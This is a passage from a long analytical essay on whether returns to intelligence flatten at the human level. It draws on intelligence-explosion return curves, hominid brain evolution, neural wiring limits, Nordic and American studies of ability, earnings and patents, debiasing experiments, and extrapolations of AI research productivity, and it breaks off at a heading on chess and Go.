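Even with clean measurements, people can usually explain away an unwelcome result. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that everyone in the debate write down a *return curve*, a formula that relates what goes into improving a mind to what comes out. They would also state which past observations would rule out which curves, and how smooth they assume the curves are. He wanted them to start with many possible curves, discard those that conflict with the record, and make predictions from all the rest, rather than pick the one curve that fits history best.

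He gave three scenarios as a starting point. In the "intelligence fizzle", an AI that puts w units of mental work into improving itself gains only log(w), the natural log. If w is 1,000, the gain is 6.908. If the AI adds this gain to its original work and tries again, it gets log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve only logarithmically more than one, and chipmakers would stop building factories because faster chips weren't worth the cost. In the "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In the "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself rapidly with the hardware and software it can already get.

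These predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade, which counts against the fizzle scenario's prediction about chips, unless the investors are mistaken. Yudkowsky thought that history rules out most regular curves that don't lead to an intelligence explosion. He admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model produced results contrary to his view, he would probably expect to find a problem in the model, which is a good reason to agree on the test before seeing the results.

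Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a later attempt to judge the matter from data, argues that if AI took over AI research, the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Even if that is right, we would still need a separate test of whether a system slightly better than the best human gains much in medicine, business or war.

Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on an assumption about smoothness. He objected to the idea that AI will advance to the human level and then halt, because the curve would need an "unexplained irregularity" just where people happen to be. Some readers replied that returns need not follow one curve across the subhuman, human and superhuman ranges, or across different kinds of task. They have a point, because a straight line and a curve that flattens just above the best human fit all the data from below that level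 equally well. Ord's sketch of an intelligence explosion changes shape several times, from exponential growth to something faster, then to a steeper exponential and finally to a plateau. Yudkowsky also listed the slope near the human level as an open question.

Both sides could accept a curve with bends, as long as whoever draws it says in advance where it bends and why. One possible reason for a bend near the human level is the abstraction barrier, which would hold back systems that learn mostly from human writing. If that is the cause, systems that learn without human examples should pass the best humans without slowing down, whereas they should slow down too if people are near the limit of what any mind can do.

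No evidence could count against some arguments. Yudkowsky suggested that a smarter mind would seek out opportunities we don't know about, so surprises should, on average, raise our estimate of what it could do. He conceded that this argument seems impossible to defeat, which would make it "insensitive to reality". He said his case for an intelligence explosion didn't depend on it, but he couldn't say how people should argue about it. An opponent has the same problem if they answer every AI success by predicting that some undiscovered bottleneck will absorb the gain.

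## What evolution and the brain suggest

Natural selection has been reshaping animal brains for hundreds of millions of years. If a somewhat more intelligent person would do much better than the rest of us, we might expect our ancestors to have evolved that extra intelligence already. They didn't, so perhaps it wouldn't help much. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this kind of objection the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. Of any drug or genetic change meant to improve healthy people, they ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody has a good answer, they suspect the improvement has a large hidden drawback.

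### Answers to the challenge

Sometimes the answer is that conditions have changed. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. For hunter-gatherers who often ran short of food, a brain that needed more energy could be fatal even if it thought better. Where food is cheap, a person with that brain would just need to eat somewhat more. Hunter-gatherers also seem to have had little need to count beyond five or ten, and someone absorbed in an abstract problem might not have noticed a predator. Many jobs today, however, reward mathematics and long concentration.

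But more of a mental ability isn't always better, even without predators. Suppose a forager finds 64 berries on each bush, picks half of the remaining berries every minute, and needs two minutes to walk to the next bush. If she stays two minutes at each bush, she gathers 12 berries a minute. A drug that made her concentrate on each bush for ten minutes would cut her rate to 5.3. Real stimulants seem to follow a similar pattern. Modafinil, for example, tends to help people with low test scores more than people with high ones. Being strong in one ability can also make someone weaker in another. Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian with an apparently limitless memory, had trouble remembering faces because every change of expression looked new to him.

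So if natural selection has already set human attention near its best level, a designer who changes only that level will probably make things worse. This doesn't limit a designer who can change the rest of the system. A forager with quicker hands, who picks three quarters of the remaining berries every minute, would do best to stay one minute at each bush. She would gather 16 berries a minute, more than the slower forager can gather however she divides her time.

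Another answer to the challenge is that natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, and people want other things as well. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of mathematical ability, which might help someone find a better job or enjoy the beauty of mathematics without leading to more children. They still want a plausible account of how the extra ability would have reduced reproduction, because the unknown drawback could otherwise be a serious illness.

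Evolution also can't produce every useful design; no animal can grow a fast silicon chip, for example. A species can get stuck with a poor design when every small change makes it worse, even though a large change would make it better. Improvements spread slowly, too. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, a mutation that increases fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

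Evolution couldn't make silicon chips, but according to Bostrom and Sandberg, that answers the challenge for AI only if evolution also couldn't have reached the same result in another way. Larger or better organised brains made of ordinary neurons seem possible, so we still need to know why people don't have them. If such brains would have used too much energy or made birth too dangerous, extra intelligence may be very valuable to a machine that has neither problem. If extra intelligence had stopped being useful, the challenge is a real argument for flat returns, at least for the life that our ancestors led.

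### The growth of hominid brains

Yudkowsky argues that the history of the hominids, meaning humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, counts against sharply diminishing returns. He reasons that an animal can spend energy on its brain, its immune system or any other organ, and that selection favours animals that spend it where it most helps survival and reproduction. In a species that has had time to adapt, the last unit of energy spent on each organ should therefore bring the same benefit.

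Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking were of little use, or extra neurons barely improved it, selection would favour a smaller brain and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better organisation made additional brain tissue more valuable. This is similar to the Jevons paradox in economics, where people may buy so much more light when lamps become more efficient that their total spending on lighting rises.

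This argument rules out very flat returns, but returns could still have diminished. Let the amount of thinking be brain size times efficiency, and let every gram of brain cost the same energy. The brain size with the largest benefit after costs then depends on how the benefit of thinking grows:

| How the benefit grows with thinking | Best brain size after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| As the square root | 2 times as large |
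| As the cube root | 1.41 times as large |
| As the logarithm | Unchanged |
| Towards a ceiling, as 1 − 1/thinking | 0.71 times as large |

Returns diminish in every row, but brains still grow in the first two. In this model, the growth of hominid brains shows that the benefit of thinking increased faster than the logarithm of the amount of thinking. That is enough to reject the fizzle scenario for our ancestors, but it doesn't show that returns stayed constant.

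The timing of the growth is further evidence. In Yudkowsky's account, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from us. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the later stage should have taken much longer than the earlier one. He admits that these fossils are arbitrary markers and relies more on a graph of brain size over time, which looks either straight or slightly steeper towards the present.

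Perhaps the improvements did become harder to find, and progress kept its pace only because hominids competed more and more with their brains. Yudkowsky thinks there is some room for this, but that population genetics limits it. A new mutation that increases fitness by a small share s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N it takes about

2 ln(N) / s generations

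to do so. With a population of 500,000 and an advantage of 3%, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. If the advantage were 0.03%, the chance would be 0.06% and the spread would take about 87,500 generations, or more than two million years. If the benefit of each new mutation had fallen that far, hominid brains would almost have stopped improving. The exception he allows is sexual selection. If people preferred partners who seemed even slightly smarter, a tiny gain in thinking could have brought a large gain in offspring.

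The evidence from recent human evolution, which is the closest to the human level, is less favourable to steep returns. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so there has probably been no strong selection for larger brains recently. Difficult births could explain this, but Yudkowsky points out that some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. He accepts that either the reproductive benefit of thinking or the benefit of extra brain tissue may have levelled off. However, brains stop evolving to be larger when the disadvantages of an extra gram of tissue outweigh its benefits, which can happen while those benefits are still large.

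The evidence is also subject to a selection effect. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, any observers will come from a planet where it did. Yudkowsky compares this to a crowd of lockpickers with five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will have spent roughly equal time on each lock, even if one was ten times as hard as another. By the same reasoning, the most improbable steps in the history of life should be spread fairly evenly over billions of years. The stage between *Australopithecus* and us took only a few million years, which is too short for it to be one of those steps, so it was probably not much harder than it looks.

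If evolution managed that stage so quickly without foresight, engineers might too. Freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things because half a wheel is useless, but an engineer can plan a whole one in advance. Yudkowsky therefore expects each stage of intelligence to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution. He would be astonished if they needed 80 years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach the human level, since our brains share most of their structure with those of chimpanzees. The prediction is less useful for systems that don't develop in the order our ancestors did. A language model can write a legal contract without ever having had the abilities of *Homo erectus*, so we can't use the fossil record to predict which of the model's remaining weaknesses will be hard to fix.

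### Language and culture

Much of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees can do, such as landing on the moon, comes from knowledge that people built up over many generations. Crediting the whole difference to a brain four times as large would overstate the returns to brain size. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has described European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, because the explorers didn't know how to find and prepare the food. Grace makes the same point by comparing a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an average person in America today, who is less intelligent but has far more power and can order drinks from across the ocean.

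A small improvement in how well people pass on knowledge can have a large effect. Suppose that each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share q of everything it knows. Its total then settles at

1 / (1 − q)

This comes to 10 units if q is 90%, and to 100 if q is 99%. If everyone became twice as inventive but q stayed at 90%, the total would reach only 20. Someone who looked at the totals might mistake the effect of better teaching for a huge increase in intelligence.

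Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously, because if language was a threshold that a species crosses only once, a mind better than ours can't make the same gain again. But he doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra even after a million years of transferring skills directly from brain to brain, so individual intelligence must also have mattered. He also doubts that a species as young as ours is already 99% of the way across the threshold. The printing press came long after speech and writing, and the industrial revolution that followed brought larger gains than speech or writing did.

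Machines may have more to gain from sharing knowledge than from being individually brilliant. People have to teach each child from the beginning, while a company can copy a trained system exactly. If nothing were lost between generations, the total in the model above would never settle. A machine can also start with the knowledge that people have already written down, but people can use that knowledge too, so the machine gains an advantage only if it can use it better or faster.

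Even if we knew exactly how much each increase in intelligence helped our ancestors reproduce, we would not know how much it would help science and technology. Extra intelligence does not help a hunter who already outwits every deer, but it might let a chemist solve a problem that no one else has solved. Conversely, sexual selection could have favored differences in intelligence too small to matter to a chemist.

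### Which physical limits apply to machines

The width of the birth canal doesn't limit a machine, and energy limits it only as an expense. An adult at rest uses about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 20 watts of electricity costs about five cents a day. A machine that used a thousand times as much would cost $48 a day to power, which a company would readily pay for work worth thousands of dollars. A hunter-gatherer would have had to find 20% more food every day to power even one more brain.

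Wiring also gives a good reason to expect diminishing returns to brain size. Suppose a brain doubles in length, width and height, so that its volume is eight times as large. Signals between distant parts now have twice as far to go. To arrive in the same time, they must travel twice as fast, and the insulated fibres that carry long-distance signals must be about twice as thick to allow this. A fibre that is twice as long and twice as thick takes up 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the space, so the larger brain has room for no more of these fibres than before. If it keeps the thin fibres and accepts the delay, it has room for four times as many, which is still only half as many per gram of brain.

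Bostrom and Sandberg put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in humans at about 0.33, so size accounts for only about 11% of the variation. Yudkowsky observes that some people already have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent, so the extra size does not automatically produce superintelligence. Both facts suggest that simply enlarging a human brain would achieve little.

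The calculation doesn't carry over to computers, because their signals don't need thicker cables to travel faster. In the two milliseconds that a fast nerve signal takes to cross a brain, light in an optical fibre travels about 400 kilometres. Moving data between chips does take time and energy, and some programs can't divide their work among many chips. But these limits depend on the hardware and the program, and there is no reason for them to begin at the size of a human brain.

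Slow neurons limit what kinds of thinking a brain can do, as well as how fast it thinks. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so anything we do within a second, such as recognising a face, can involve only about 100 steps in sequence. Yudkowsky estimates that a conversation with one remark every five seconds for the past 150,000 years would contain about a trillion remarks, one after another. An ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out about 100 times as many steps in a day. Each of those steps does far less than a remark, so the processor isn't wiser for taking more of them, but it can finish long calculations that no brain could.

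### Ten bits a second

The output of a human mind is also slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that deliberate human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second.

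Tasks that don't depend on finger speed give similar results. A pack of cards can be arranged in about 2²²⁶ ways, so memorising a shuffled pack means taking in about 226 bits. The world record in 2018 was 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Other tasks in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits a second, for choosing a response to a signal, to as many as 50, for recognising objects. By contrast, the light receptors in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10, as much as the whole person. Nobody has a satisfying explanation for the gap. At 10 bits a second for 16 waking hours a day, 80 years would add up to only about two gigabytes.

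*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure counts only differences that change the result of a task, so a typist who presses a key harder adds nothing to it. It also doesn't measure the quality of a decision. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one takes about five bits whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster. A mind could therefore make far better choices than ours at the same 10 bits a second, or run far faster without choosing any better.

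Some of the slowness of human thinking may come from changed conditions. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* quotes Zheng and Meister's suggestion that our ancestors lived where "the world is slow enough to make survival possible". If that is right, there was little selection pressure for people to be faster, and a machine that reads, writes and trades with other machines operates in a much faster world. A direct link between a human brain and a computer, which Zheng and Meister joke might eventually match the speed of a phone call, probably wouldn't let a person keep up.

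### Damaged brains and better designs

The brains of the brightest and the slowest people look almost the same. Some writers have inferred that their designs differ little, so a machine that reached the bottom of the human range would pass the top almost immediately. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that this doesn't follow, because the brightest people may be better copies of the same design. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can hardly move. A slow car with a broken fuel tank may take only an afternoon to repair, because somebody has already designed a fast car, but an engineer whose first car is equally slow may need two centuries to build a fast one.

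In people, the equivalent of a broken fuel tank might be a large number of slightly harmful mutations, which biologists call *mutational load*. New mutations appear in every generation, and selection gradually removes them. If each child receives U new ones on average, and each reduces the number of offspring by a share s, the average number per person settles at

U / s

With invented values of 1 for U and 1% for s, people carry 100 harmful mutations on average. If mutations are spread among people at random, the standard deviation is 10 (the square root of 100), so about 95% of people carry between 80 and 120. These differences could produce a wide range of ability. But the formula doesn't include how hard it was to evolve the brain or how hard it would be to design a better one, so the range would be the same whether the brain's design took one million years to evolve or a hundred million.

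Grace argues that mutations could explain much, though not necessarily all, of the difference among people. As long as this is plausible, she says, the width of the human range is weak evidence about how quickly AI will cross it. She adds that the range would be more informative if the harm from one mutation were usually about as large as the gain from one step of design improvement.

Mutational load also suggests that there is headroom. In the example, even the luckiest of eight billion people would carry more than 40 harmful mutations. The human design would then never have worked at its best in anyone, and a mind with the same design but no harmful mutations might surpass every person who has ever lived. This assumes that removing mutations keeps helping far beyond the range of living people, which nobody has tested. This kind of headroom also doesn't help AI developers much, since they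 have no mutation-free human design to copy.

Most of the biological evidence therefore concerns how hard it is to produce a better mind. Hominid brains improved without needing exponentially more tissue, and the energy, wiring and birth limits that made it hard for our ancestors' brains to grow further either don't apply to machines or take effect at a different size. This makes it less likely that the human level is a natural stopping place. How useful a better mind would be is a separate question, because natural selection favored traits that led to more surviving children, and later scientific achievements depended on knowledge that no single person produced.

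## What differences among people show

Researchers can learn about what a better mind would achieve by testing young people's ability and checking decades later what they have earned, invented or published. If returns to intelligence flatten near the top of the human range, the most able people should do hardly better than those just below them.

### Pay and test scores

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked the test scores of 59,387 Swedish men to their later wages. The men took a compulsory military test, scored from 1 to 9, at age 18 or 19, and the researchers averaged their wages over eleven years around age 40. The average score rose strongly with pay over most of the range. Above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly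 lower than the men just below them. Yet the top 1% earned twice as much as the next 2%, according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works.

It would be easy to conclude that intelligence stops paying off at about 115. But Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the ability of people with high pay, which is different from the pay of people with high ability. Suppose that 10 brilliant people and 1,000 able people look for work, with the following results:

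| | Brilliant people | Able people | Brilliant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top jobs | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Good jobs | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Other jobs | 4 | 940 | 0.4% |

A brilliant person is ten times as likely as an able one to get a top job. Brilliance raises the chance of getting a good job, but among people who already have good jobs, it doesn't raise the chance of getting a top one. As a result, brilliant people hold 9% of both good and top jobs. Comparing only those two groups would make the benefit of intelligence appear to level off.

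Luck could produce the slight fall in cognitive ability among the top 1% of earners. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. The most skilled people succeed often anyway, so a lucky start adds little to their record. Moderately skilled people are far more numerous, and those who get a lucky start can outnumber the most skilled at the very top.

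The plateau may also be peculiar to the Swedish data. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis on Finnish conscripts and found that average ability rose faster towards the top. The best-paid 1% of men scored on average at the 80th percentile of the test, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of pay, who scored only 8 above men at the 80th. The data even understated the highest wages, because the statistics office had replaced every wage in the top 1% with that group's median. Terviö also looked at earnings by test score, which is closer to our question, and found that they rose at every level of ability and slightly faster near the top.

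He then joined Bratsberg and Rogeberg for a larger study, which appeared in print in 2025. The study used records of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, and again found the steepest slope at the top, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The best-paid 1% scored about one standard deviation above median earners, which is roughly the gap a straight-line relationship would produce. If ability and pay had a correlation of 0.4 and both followed a bell curve, the top 1% of earners would average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean.

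Terviö called the difference between Sweden and Finland a mystery. He suggested that it might arise because wage data leave out the part of business owners' income that comes as profits or rising share values, or because future top earners in Sweden tried less hard on the test. Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income* suggests that ability matters more later in a career, but the Swedish and Finnish studies both measured earnings at about 35 to 45, so career stage is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

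Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that income from capital rose more with ability than wages did among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975. They estimate that an increase in ability associated with 22% higher earnings from work is also associated with about 80% higher income from interest, dividends and capital gains. The difference shrank but remained large when they compared brothers. They left out men with no capital income from this comparison, and they didn't test whether the curve flattens at the top. Still, a study of wages alone may miss much of what very able people gain.

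Pay also depends on how a country sets wages. The National Bureau of Economic Research paper *Wage Compression Drives Nordic Income Equality* estimates that one standard deviation more cognitive skill goes with 10–12% higher hourly pay in the Nordic countries and 23–24% higher pay in Britain and the United States. The spread of skills is similar in all of these countries, so the same ability earns more in some than in others. Pay can also rise when ability doesn't. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found no evidence that talent in Swedish finance had improved, on average or at the top, while pay there surged.

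### Patents, publications and the top 1%

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested the popular belief that extra intelligence stops helping, or does harm, above an IQ of about 100 or 120. They compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life, using four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Where ability made a difference, the relationship was close to a straight line. Ability accounted for about a quarter of the differences among people in some outcomes and almost none in others. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning, reported mostly negligible differences between low, average and high IQ groups in its own data.

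These samples can rule out a plateau at 120, but they contain few people from the very top. Out of 48,558 people, we would expect only about 49 to be in the top 0.1% of ability.

*Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 people. Researchers found most of them by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American exam for students about to leave high school. Many of those it identified would have scored nearly full marks on a test for their own age, but the SAT separated them. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) say that over a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1%, and that differences within that 1% matter for later achievement.

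In one group from the study, 4.8% of people in the bottom quarter of the top 1% later obtained a patent, compared with 13.2% in the top quarter. The share with incomes in the highest 5% rose from 4.8% to 10.5% between the same two groups. To test whether longer university training explained these differences, Park, Lubinski and Benbow followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years and compared those whose highest degree was at the same level (*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, 2008). People with higher early maths scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate.

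Results for people with even higher scores are harder to interpret. In 2013 Kell, Lubinski and Benbow reported on 320 people who had scored among the top 1 in 10,000 before they were 13. By age 38, 44% had doctorates and 15% had at least one patent. That patent rate is hardly higher than the 13.2% in the top quarter of the top 1%. However, some of the 320 qualified through verbal ability alone, and people with that profile are more likely to go into the humanities, where there is little to patent. We would need to compare people with similar interests before concluding that returns had flattened.

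The children who scored highest at 12 may also have had keener parents or better teachers, which would help them later regardless of their ability. Counting people with at least one patent also gives a better mousetrap the same weight as a new class of antibiotics. So the study is good evidence that achievement keeps rising with scores within the top 1%, but it can't show how much more valuable that achievement becomes.

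Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it is compatible with these findings. An employer has a budget and often can't tell which of two excellent candidates is better, so a small advantage in ability may add little to an executive's salary. A patent office accepts only new inventions, so the same advantage can decide whether someone gets a patent. The Finnish data fit this explanation. About 7% of men with the highest score in the test of visual and spatial reasoning are inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

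### Income and power

Grace observes more broadly that high IQ brings a modest amount of extra income and little power. If intelligence were the main source of power, we would expect the cleverest people to be running the world, and mostly they aren't. The pay figures support her on income. If each standard deviation of skill added 24% to a person's pay, the highest estimate above, someone three standard deviations above average (about one person in 740) would earn 1.9 times as much as an average person. At the Nordic rate of 11%, they would earn less than 1.4 times as much.

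Some evidence on power counts against Grace's view. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* looks at American leaders such as members of Congress, judges and chief executives. About half had attended universities whose average test scores fall in the top 1%. The share ranged from 20.6% of members of the House of Representatives to 90.1% of academics who went to the World Economic Forum in Davos. If attendance is a fair sign of ability, people in the top 1% are about 50 times as common among leaders as in the population. But it is a rough sign, since these universities also admit the children of the powerful and introduce students to one another. And there are so few leaders that nearly everyone in the top 1% still has no unusual power, which is consistent with her view.

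Even so, her observation may be a poor guide to what a more intelligent machine could do. People all have much the same kind of brain, and some of the difference between them may come from harmful mutations rather than better designs. Three standard deviations might be small compared with the gap between us and a mind of a different design. This objection weakens her evidence, but it isn't evidence that greater intelligence would bring large returns, because returns could still be flat across a wider gap.

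Another problem is that everyone shares in what the cleverest people invent. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. At that rate, an inventor who made the world $100 million richer would keep $2 million, so her income would understate what her intelligence achieved by a factor of 50. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* mentions a more extreme estimate, that about a hundred scientists have saved over 5.5 billion lives. Somebody else would eventually have made most of these discoveries, so each scientist should get credit only for making them sooner, but even that would be worth far more than any salary. Sharing also reduces the personal advantage of being clever, since a person of average ability can use a phone that she could never have designed.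 An AI that kept its inventions to itself would keep both their value and its advantage over others.

People also want different things. Many of the most talented mathematicians would rather prove theorems than run a bank, and may turn down higher pay to do it. If most very intelligent people aren't trying to get rich or powerful, we can't judge from their incomes how well they would do if they tried. A better test would compare people with the same ambitions and different abilities, but studies of whole populations rarely have data on each person's goals.

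### Training people out of biases

None of this evidence isolates the effect of removing biases, because intelligent people aren't reliably less biased. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West reported seven studies in which ability had little or no relationship with many classic errors, including the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect, anchoring (being pulled towards a number one has just seen) and the sunk-cost effect (sticking with something because one has already paid for it). Ability did help people avoid some other errors, such as sometimes guessing the less likely of two outcomes when always guessing the likelier one would win more often. The participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the general public, so the true relationships are probably somewhat stronger.

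If this is right, someone with an IQ of 145 may earn and invent more than an average person while making many of the same mistakes. This could be because the mistakes do little harm, or removing them could bring a gain that intelligence alone doesn't. Only experiments that change people's biases can show which is true.

Training can reduce biases. In two experiments, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game or watch a video once. Each experiment covered three different biases, six in all, including anchoring and confirmation bias. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% at both times. But the participants knew what the training was about, and the later tests resembled the training.

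Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore tested 290 graduate students who didn't know that anyone was measuring their biases. The students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the obvious reading of the data supports the wrong choice. Some happened to have the training before the case and others after it. Those trained beforehand were less likely to make the wrong choice. This is close to the experiment with loan officers proposed earlier, but no money or lives were at stake, so we still don't know how much the training would help at work.

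Forecasting tournaments come closer to measuring that. Chang and colleagues (2016) analysed four years of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence services, in which volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. Some volunteers received less than an hour of training in techniques such as using base rates and averaging several estimates. Their Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of untrained volunteers in every year.

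Whether this gain is small depends on how much of the error is avoidable. Suppose untrained forecasters average a score of 0.20, of which 0.14 is unavoidable error. A 10% improvement lowers the score to 0.18, so under an hour of training removes a third of the avoidable error. If only 0.05 were unavoidable, the same training would remove about 13% of it. Nobody can observe the unavoidable part directly, so the tournaments show that correcting errors helps, but not how much further it could go. They also don't show whether the trained forecasters would use their better forecasts to make better decisions.

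Another approach is to look at whether good decision-makers have better lives. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) gave people seven tests of decision-making, including tests of whether the wording of a choice swayed them and whether they could ignore sunk costs. They also asked about bad events that better decisions might have prevented, such as bankruptcy. People who did well on the tests reported fewer such events, even after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability and social background. Good decisions may have prevented trouble, or people with calmer lives may have found the tests easier. The measure also counts only bad events, so someone who has avoided them all can't score any better, however much more she might have achieved.

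In *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* (2009), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted that ordinary good sense is very useful, but doubted that studying biases and probability theory in depth, as readers of the forum LessWrong did, adds much benefit. If it did, people who had done so should be conspicuously successful, and he didn't think they were. He suspected that weakness of will was part of the reason, since people can know the best course of action and still not follow it.

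The best reply is that a real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed by someone looking around a forum. If careful training raised people's earnings by 10%, researchers would need about 1,100 trained and 1,100 untrained people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming a typical spread of earnings, because earnings vary so much for other reasons. The readers had also chosen their hobby themselves, and reading about biases may not remove them. Alexander's observation is therefore much stronger evidence against a huge benefit, such as a tenfold increase in earnings, than against a moderate one. It applies only partly to machines, because a machine that worked out the best course of action might have no trouble following it. The machine would still face the other obstacles he had in mind, such as luck and a shortage of decisions where careful thought changes the answer.

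### Beyond the best researchers

Forecasts of AI progress often depend on how much an AI researcher better than any human would contribute. No such AI exists yet, so some forecasters extrapolate from the differences among human researchers. A small minority of scientists produce a large share of the papers and an even larger share of the important ones. If each step up in ability multiplies output among people, steps beyond the human range may do the same.

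In *What Does 10x-ing Effective Compute Get You?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, extrapolated partly from the range of human ability to estimate what further progress would bring once AI systems match top human experts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, builds a similar extrapolation into its forecasting model, focusing on *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. This focus is sensible because better taste, unlike faster thinking alone, can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments.

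The basic calculation assumes that output is multiplied by the same factor for each standard deviation of ability. If the best researcher in a thousand, who is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, produces r times as much as the median researcher, then one who is z standard deviations above it produces

r^(z / 3.09)

times as much. The table shows what this implies for an AI at six standard deviations, a level that one researcher in a billion would reach if ability followed a bell curve that far. The values of r are invented:

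| Best in a thousand, compared with the median (r) | AI compared with the median | AI compared with the best in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 5 times | 23 times | 4.6 times |
| 20 times | 336 times | 17 times |

The answer depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured reliably. Estimating it by counting papers or citations would probably make it too large. A scientist who succeeds early gets more money, better students and a bigger laboratory, all of which increase her output, as in Denrell and Liu's model of luck. Suppose the most productive researcher in a thousand produces 20 times as much as the median one, but the correlation between ability and the logarithm of output is only 0.5, with the rest of the spread coming from luck and resources. An AI at six standard deviations of ability would then produce 18 times as much as the median researcher, rather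 than the 336 times shown in the table. Asking researchers how good their colleagues are avoids some of these problems, but prizes and publication lists can also influence their ratings.

The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that the skew arises because a researcher's output is the product of several factors, such as finding a good problem, working on it effectively, recognising a result and writing it up. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each of eight factors would then produce about 26 times as much. If Shockley was right, a machine would have to be good at every factor to get the full benefit. A machine that was twice as good as the best human at four factors and half as good at the other four would produce only as much as that human.

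The table measures ability in standard deviations, which describe how people differ, so to turn it into a forecast for AI we also have to know how much computing each standard deviation takes. If r is 5, a standard deviation multiplies output per researcher by 1.68. If each one needs ten times as much computing as the last, then ten times the computing brings only 68% more output. If each needs only twice as much, ten times the computing brings 5.6 times the output. We can't learn which is closer to the truth from the spread among people, since people don't become better researchers by growing larger brains.

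Finally, research taste may have a ceiling that the formula leaves out. Suppose that one in five of the best researcher's experiments teaches her something useful, and that all useful results are equally valuable. Someone who ran only useful experiments could learn at most five times as much from the same number, so the 17-fold advantage in the last row of the table would be impossible. It could still be possible if some results were worth far more than others and the AI was better at finding those, or if the AI thought of experiments that no person would have tried.

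## What happened where machines passed people

When a machine beats the best people at a task, its lead is a minimum estimate of how far performance can rise above theirs. If the lead keeps growing as developers improve the machine, returns in that field didn't flatten at the human level. Chess has the longest record of this kind. In 2026 machines also reached or passed the best people in parts of forecasting, persuasion and mathematics.

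### Chess and Go

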